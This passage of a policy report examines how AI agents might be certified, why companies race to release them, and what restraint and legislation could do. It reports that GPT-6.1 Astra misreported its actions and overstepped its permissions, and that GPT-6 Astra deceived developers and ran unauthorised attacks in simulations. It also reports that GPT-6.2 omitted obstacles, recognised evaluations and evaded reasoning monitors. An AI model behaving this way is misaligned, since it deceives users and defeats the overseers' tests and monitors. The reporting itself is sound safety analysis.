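An airliner flies between airports, and the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but OpenAI describes its dots as "built to handle everything". A certifier would struggle to decide what to test in such an agent, under which conditions, and what to count as a failure. People can more easily agree that an aircraft has crashed than that an email to a landlord was misleading.

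The certifier could avoid some of this by approving only particular functions of the agent. For example, it might approve purchases of up to $200 from shops that accept returns, and treat messages to strangers separately. But functions that are harmless alone can cause harm together. The FAA warns that several aircraft failures, each minor or major by itself, may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination, and it expects manufacturers to look for such combinations. There are far more combinations to check in an agent with access to 4,000 apps than in an aircraft.

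Opponents of certification can also argue that most of an agent's mistakes are trivial. That's a good reason not to require approval for software that compares shoe prices, but certification can distinguish trivial failures from serious ones, as it already does in aviation. The rules are stricter for flight controls than for a passenger's film screen, and the FAA sets no limit on how often a fault with no effect on safety may occur.

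A more awkward objection is that the Wright brothers flew in 1903, more than 20 years before the US government began certifying aircraft, and engineers learned much of what they know from crashes. If regulators had then demanded a failure rate of one per billion flight hours, nobody would have flown.

This is true, and it's a fair argument against demanding the same proof from agents now. But crashes made flying safer because people investigated them, published the causes and changed the aircraft. A misleading message leaves no physical evidence, so people may learn nothing from it without logs, labels and a duty to report. Anyone who wants to release agents early to learn from their accidents should also want these measures.

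The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society needs to slow AI down in high-stakes work, because it already spreads slowly there. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that it takes time to turn a new ability into a useful product, and more time for organisations to learn to use that product, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are involved. One of their examples is the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when outsiders evaluated it in a hospital.

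Their argument is persuasive for air traffic control, where a cautious institution decides what to buy. It's less reassuring about hospitals, since hundreds of them had adopted Epic's tool before the poor results came out. It also applies poorly to consumer agents, because a user who trusts one with groceries may then give it more serious work, such as setting a medication reminder, without any hospital committee reviewing that decision. In OpenAI's tests, Operator put a medication reminder on the wrong date.

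Consumer agents also spread much faster than aircraft. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash, while Muse gained more than 10 million users in about six weeks. A rare fault in an agent could therefore reach millions of people before anyone investigates the first case.

### Which practices transfer to agents

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limits for worse failures | Yes | Developers can hold disclosed addresses to a far lower rate than wrong orders |
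| Verifying that people respond as the design assumes | Yes | Developers can insert harmful requests and count how many users refuse |
| Independent accident investigation | Yes, for agents in a developer's cloud | Logs can show each action, if investigators have a right to see them |
| Expanding step by step | Yes | Developers can add tools and users gradually, as Waymo added roads |
| Independent backups | In part | Two models may make the same mistake |
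| Protected reporting of near misses | In part | Employees can report them, but outsiders may not know that an agent was involved |
| Trials with a control group | In part | Random comparison works, but recipients of messages haven't consented |
| Approving changes in advance | In part | Fixed tests can cover many updates, but not new abilities that nobody expected |
| Published rates against a human benchmark | In part | Developers can count agents' errors, but nobody has comparable figures for people |
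| One certificate for the whole product | No, for general-purpose agents | They have no fixed task or operating conditions |
| Calculating a failure rate of one in a billion | No | Nobody can list all the ways a model might fail, or how likely each one is |

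## Why companies release agents quickly, and what has made them wait

Developers could adopt most of these practices without waiting for a regulator. But trials, staged releases and outside investigations take time, and a company that waits for them may lose customers to a rival.

### Three weeks between Muse and Dots

OpenAI announced Dots three weeks after Meta launched Muse in September 2026. TechSpot presented Dots as a competitor to an agent that was already "getting a lot of attention".

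Nearly every AI launch comes a few weeks after a rival's, so the dates can't show that Muse pushed OpenAI to release Dots. OpenAI unveiled Dots three weeks after Muse came out, but an agent that works with 4,000 apps takes longer than that to build, and OpenAI had probably already scheduled the annual conference where it unveiled Dots. Muse could still have affected how finished OpenAI wanted Dots to be. The release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro a month earlier, and Fortune (2025) reported speculation that Google's progress had surprised OpenAI.

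Written policies are better evidence of competitive pressure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change publicly and first checking that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's requirements depend partly on what other developers release.

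In the same update, OpenAI stopped using the framework to assess whether models could manipulate people. Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that "one has to wonder" whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to handle the risk through the terms of service, partly because manipulation is hard to test for before release.

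### What a company gains by being first

Companies that release agents early keep their users partly because switching is a nuisance. Someone who has connected a mailbox, told the agent their shoe size and saved a dozen "Always allow" rules would have to start again with a competitor, while someone who only asks a chatbot questions can switch by opening another web page.

The company with the most users also learns faster. A fault that appears ten times a day among Muse's 2.5 million daily users would appear only once every two and a half days among a rival's 100,000. Companies competing for users are therefore partly competing for evidence, and the winner could end up with the safer agent if it uses that evidence well. Its lead may not last, however, since MySpace lost its own.

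Investors and customers can also punish a company for waiting. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models when OpenAI withheld a model in September 2026. He also saw signs that investors were responding badly to talk of safety problems. He thought companies that were behind were the most tempted to hurry, and he counted Google, SpaceXAI and Meta among them.

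### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this temptation mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each has some capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

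A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back only if

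s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't tempt the follower, which is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 would let it take every precaution. If the teams are level, they take no precautions, even if their enmity is slight.

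The race is more dangerous when the teams are more hostile to each other. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous too, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. The race is safer when skill matters more than cutting corners.

More surprisingly, information can make disaster more likely. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5. Two teams that know nothing about either capability will both choose full safety. If they know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is about 42%, because teams that know they are close can see that a small cut in safety could win the race. This is slightly uncomfortable for a field that constantly publishes rankings of its models. However, the result applies to information about who is ahead, not about how carefully each company tests.

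The model fits agents only loosely. Only one team can win in it, whereas Muse and Dots can both have customers, so losing a few months to a rival is less serious than in the model. But a disaster in the model also ruins the winner, while a developer whose agent misleads a landlord loses very little, so it has less reason to be careful than a team in the model. The finding that applies best to agents is that how cautious a company can be depends on its lead, a point Zuckerberg also made about American companies.

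### When each company ships whatever the other does

A simpler game leaves out capability. Two companies each decide whether to ship an agent now or test it properly first. The numbers stand for how well each company does, with the first company's result listed first.

| | Second company waits | Second company ships |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| First company ships | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

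Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to ship an agent now or wait, and a higher payoff is better. If the second company waits, the first gets 8 by shipping and 6 by waiting. If the second ships, the first gets 4 by shipping and 2 by waiting. Shipping is better either way, and the second company faces the same choice, so both ship and get 4, though each would have gotten 6 if both had waited. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or misjudges the danger.

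Now suppose a company that ships early has to pay 3, perhaps for the harm its agent does. If the other company waits, it gets 5 by shipping and 6 by waiting. If the other company ships, it gets 1 by shipping and 2 by waiting. Waiting is now better in both cases, as it would be with any charge above 2. A charge that depends on the harm done would be better than a flat fee, because a flat fee also discourages companies from releasing a safe agent.

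Companies could also reach this outcome without a charge if they expect to face the same choice again. Suppose each company waits until the other ships, then ships in every later round. A company that ships first gains 2 immediately, then loses 2 in each later round because both get 4 instead of 6. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the company expects at least one more round on average. This is the most hopeful case for voluntary restraint, but it requires each company to see what the other is doing, and it gets harder to sustain as more companies join.

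### Can trust sell?

In the game, a company does best by shipping alone. But its agent might disclose people's addresses and drive away so many customers that shipping alone is worth 5 rather than 8. If the rival waits, the company then does better by waiting too, which is worth 6. If the rival ships, the company still does better by shipping, which is worth 4, than by waiting, which is worth 2. Since each company does best by matching the other, a credible promise to wait might be enough to make both wait.

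There is some evidence for both waiting and releasing quickly. Muse attracted millions of users despite Meta's delay. But bad publicity doesn't seem to have hurt it much, since Meta reported more than 10 million accounts within weeks of the incident at Matt Robb's door. The users who threatened to leave OpenAI objected to its caution, though people who complain online may not be typical customers.

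A careful company benefits most from trust when customers can tell it apart from a careless one, but at the end of 2025 they mostly couldn't.

### What developers disclosed about 30 agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information about 30 leading agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be publicly available, be able to act with little supervision, and handle general tasks. It also had to attract a lot of public interest or come from an important developer. Of the 30, 12 were chat products such as Claude Code, five mainly operated a web browser or device, and 13 automated work for businesses.

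Seven of the researchers recorded 45 items of information about each agent, from its price to its emergency stop, and at least one other checked each entry. They used public documents and demonstrations and didn't test the agents themselves. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

| What the researchers looked for | Number of agents, out of 30 |
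|---|---|
| A system card about the agent itself | 4 |
| Any published internal safety results | 5 |
| Any information on testing by outsiders | 7 |
| Published results on ability | 9 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is AI | 21 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers often relied on documents about the underlying model. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer points out that an agent's safety also depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies. For example, documents about the model won't show whether the agent asks the user before sending a message to their landlord.

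According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, nine of the 13 most autonomous agents had no published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Only ChatGPT agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which a shop could use to check the agent's identity.

These figures measure disclosure and are a poor guide to safety, because a developer may test its agent thoroughly and keep the results private. Some of the 21 agents without a documented practice may still disclose that they are AI, since the researchers recorded only that they had found no such documentation. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. One passage in the paper counts only two agents with their own system cards, and the university's earlier summary reported known security incidents for five agents, while the paper reports them for eight. The Index covers prominent products as of 31 December 2025, so it doesn't include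 Muse or Dots.

Even with these limits, the Index makes it hard to argue that customers were rewarding the safest developers, because a customer choosing between two agents would usually have had no safety results to compare.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. The decision came the day before the company's developer conference.

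*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gives the fullest account of the problem. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But compared with GPT-6 Astra, it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

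An agent's mistake is worse when the agent doesn't report it. A user might forgive an agent that cancels the wrong subscription and says so, because they can probably restore it the same day. If the agent doesn't mention it, they may find out weeks later.

Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI couldn't simply train the persistence away, because it also wanted to avoid what Saachi Jain called "laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. An agent that looks for another way in when a website rejects a password may be dangerous, but it would be useless if it gave up every time.

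OpenAI launched Dots the next day on the existing GPT-6 Astra. It added an appendix about Dots to that model's system card the same day, according to the card's change log. Withholding a model is therefore less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because a company can still launch a new agent on the old one. The decision kept a model with known faults out of agents, but it didn't slow their spread.

The older model, GPT-6 Astra, also had problems. OpenAI had called it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But on the day OpenAI confirmed the decision about GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that it created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The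 model often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently elsewhere, although it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Comparing each model with the previous one can prevent the release of a less safe model, but it can't show that the previous one was safe enough.

Some people suspected OpenAI was seeking publicity. Jackson thinks many people in the industry sincerely believe the dangers are real, and OpenAI would have known that investors might react badly. He gives the company credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

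### What changed in GPT-6.2

OpenAI said it would keep working with the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks later. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

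If an agent claiming a refund made an omission like this, its user could believe the claim was complete when the agent had never found the receipt. OpenAI had worried about whether the model would keep within its task and report honestly. The delay seems to have improved the first, but the second remained a problem. OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the overall result was good enough. Without an agreed standard, outsiders can't tell whether the new model met OpenAI's original requirements or OpenAI changed them.

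Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes findings from the system card that make the test results harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will handle a customer's email.

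A later post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes mostly negative reactions from users, who found the model very intelligent but poor at working out what they wanted. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Here the market does encourage better behaviour, because customers notice when an agent misunderstands them, though they are much less likely to notice when it doesn't mention an obstacle.

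### Three dismissed researchers

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, so voluntary restraint depends on whether employees feel able to object. On 9 October, 11 days after the decision to stop Astra became public, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why.

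OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

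Nobody outside the dispute can tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Companies need to protect confidential information, and someone who works on safety can break a legitimate rule. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who saw the dismissals might hesitate to tell an outside evaluator about a problem. No public evidence links the dismissals to GPT-6.1 Astra.

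### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it improves the filters that block misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

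In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most half a day for each week of delay. The estimate is small because other companies keep training their own models while Anthropic waits, and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue.

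The estimate depends on a model of future progress that nobody can check yet. It also covers only the training delay, and is little use to anyone whose main worry is an agent sending an email to the wrong person. Six weeks could be enough to fix a specific security flaw, even if it barely changes when the most powerful systems arrive. But Anthropic's existing models remain on sale, so people can keep using agents built on them.

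A company can also restrict who gets a model without delaying it for everybody. Kobie notes that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, and OpenAI planned to give GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers first. This helps when the danger comes from particular users, such as hackers, but it helps less when an agent makes mistakes while working for honest people.

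### An agreement about limits

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's announcement. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to revise them over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

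An agreement to wait could solve the problem in the simple game, because both companies do better if both wait. But each would still gain 2 by breaking it. If the penalty is 3, a company that thinks it has less than a 67% chance of being caught would gain by cheating. A binding agreement between competitors to delay products could also break competition law, unless a government allowed it.

The companies would need a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, then

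perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he had serious doubts about perplexity as a measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

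Rewarding a model for finishing tasks can make it a more capable, and possibly more stubborn, agent without making it much better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity might therefore have done nothing about GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its task and misreported what it did.

### Three proposals in Congress

A law could bind companies that don't want to wait, including those that would never sign an agreement. By 4 December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

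Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

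A rule's effect on ordinary assistants depends mainly on whether it applies to the model or to the product that uses it. Dots were a new product with access to people's email and money, but they ran on a model that OpenAI had already released. A rule covering only new models might not have applied to them, depending on how Congress defined a release.

| Approach | Effect on frontier models | Effect on ordinary assistants |
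|---|---|---|
| A company's own restraint | Delays a model that the company considers unsafe | Keeps that model out of its products, but it can launch new agents on an older one |
| An agreement between companies | Requires safeguards before models pass each limit | Little, unless the limits also cover what agents may do |
| FRONTIER Act | Government evaluations and a power to block dangerous models | Little direct effect, without binding standards |
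| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Could delay a better model, but perhaps not a new product on an approved one |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies and possible limits on the pace of progress | Gives developers a reason to prevent harm to strangers |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is closest to the charge on shipping in the simple game. It would cover harms that don't annoy customers, such as a false message to a landlord, without requiring an official to approve every new feature. But it would still face the problems of proof and small claims that weaken liability generally. An approval rule doesn't depend on victims coming forward, but the agency would have to know what to test. The MONITOR Act's focus on advanced models could leave out an agent's tools and permissions.

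Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, nearly as long as the 20 months OpenAI took to go from Operator to Dots.
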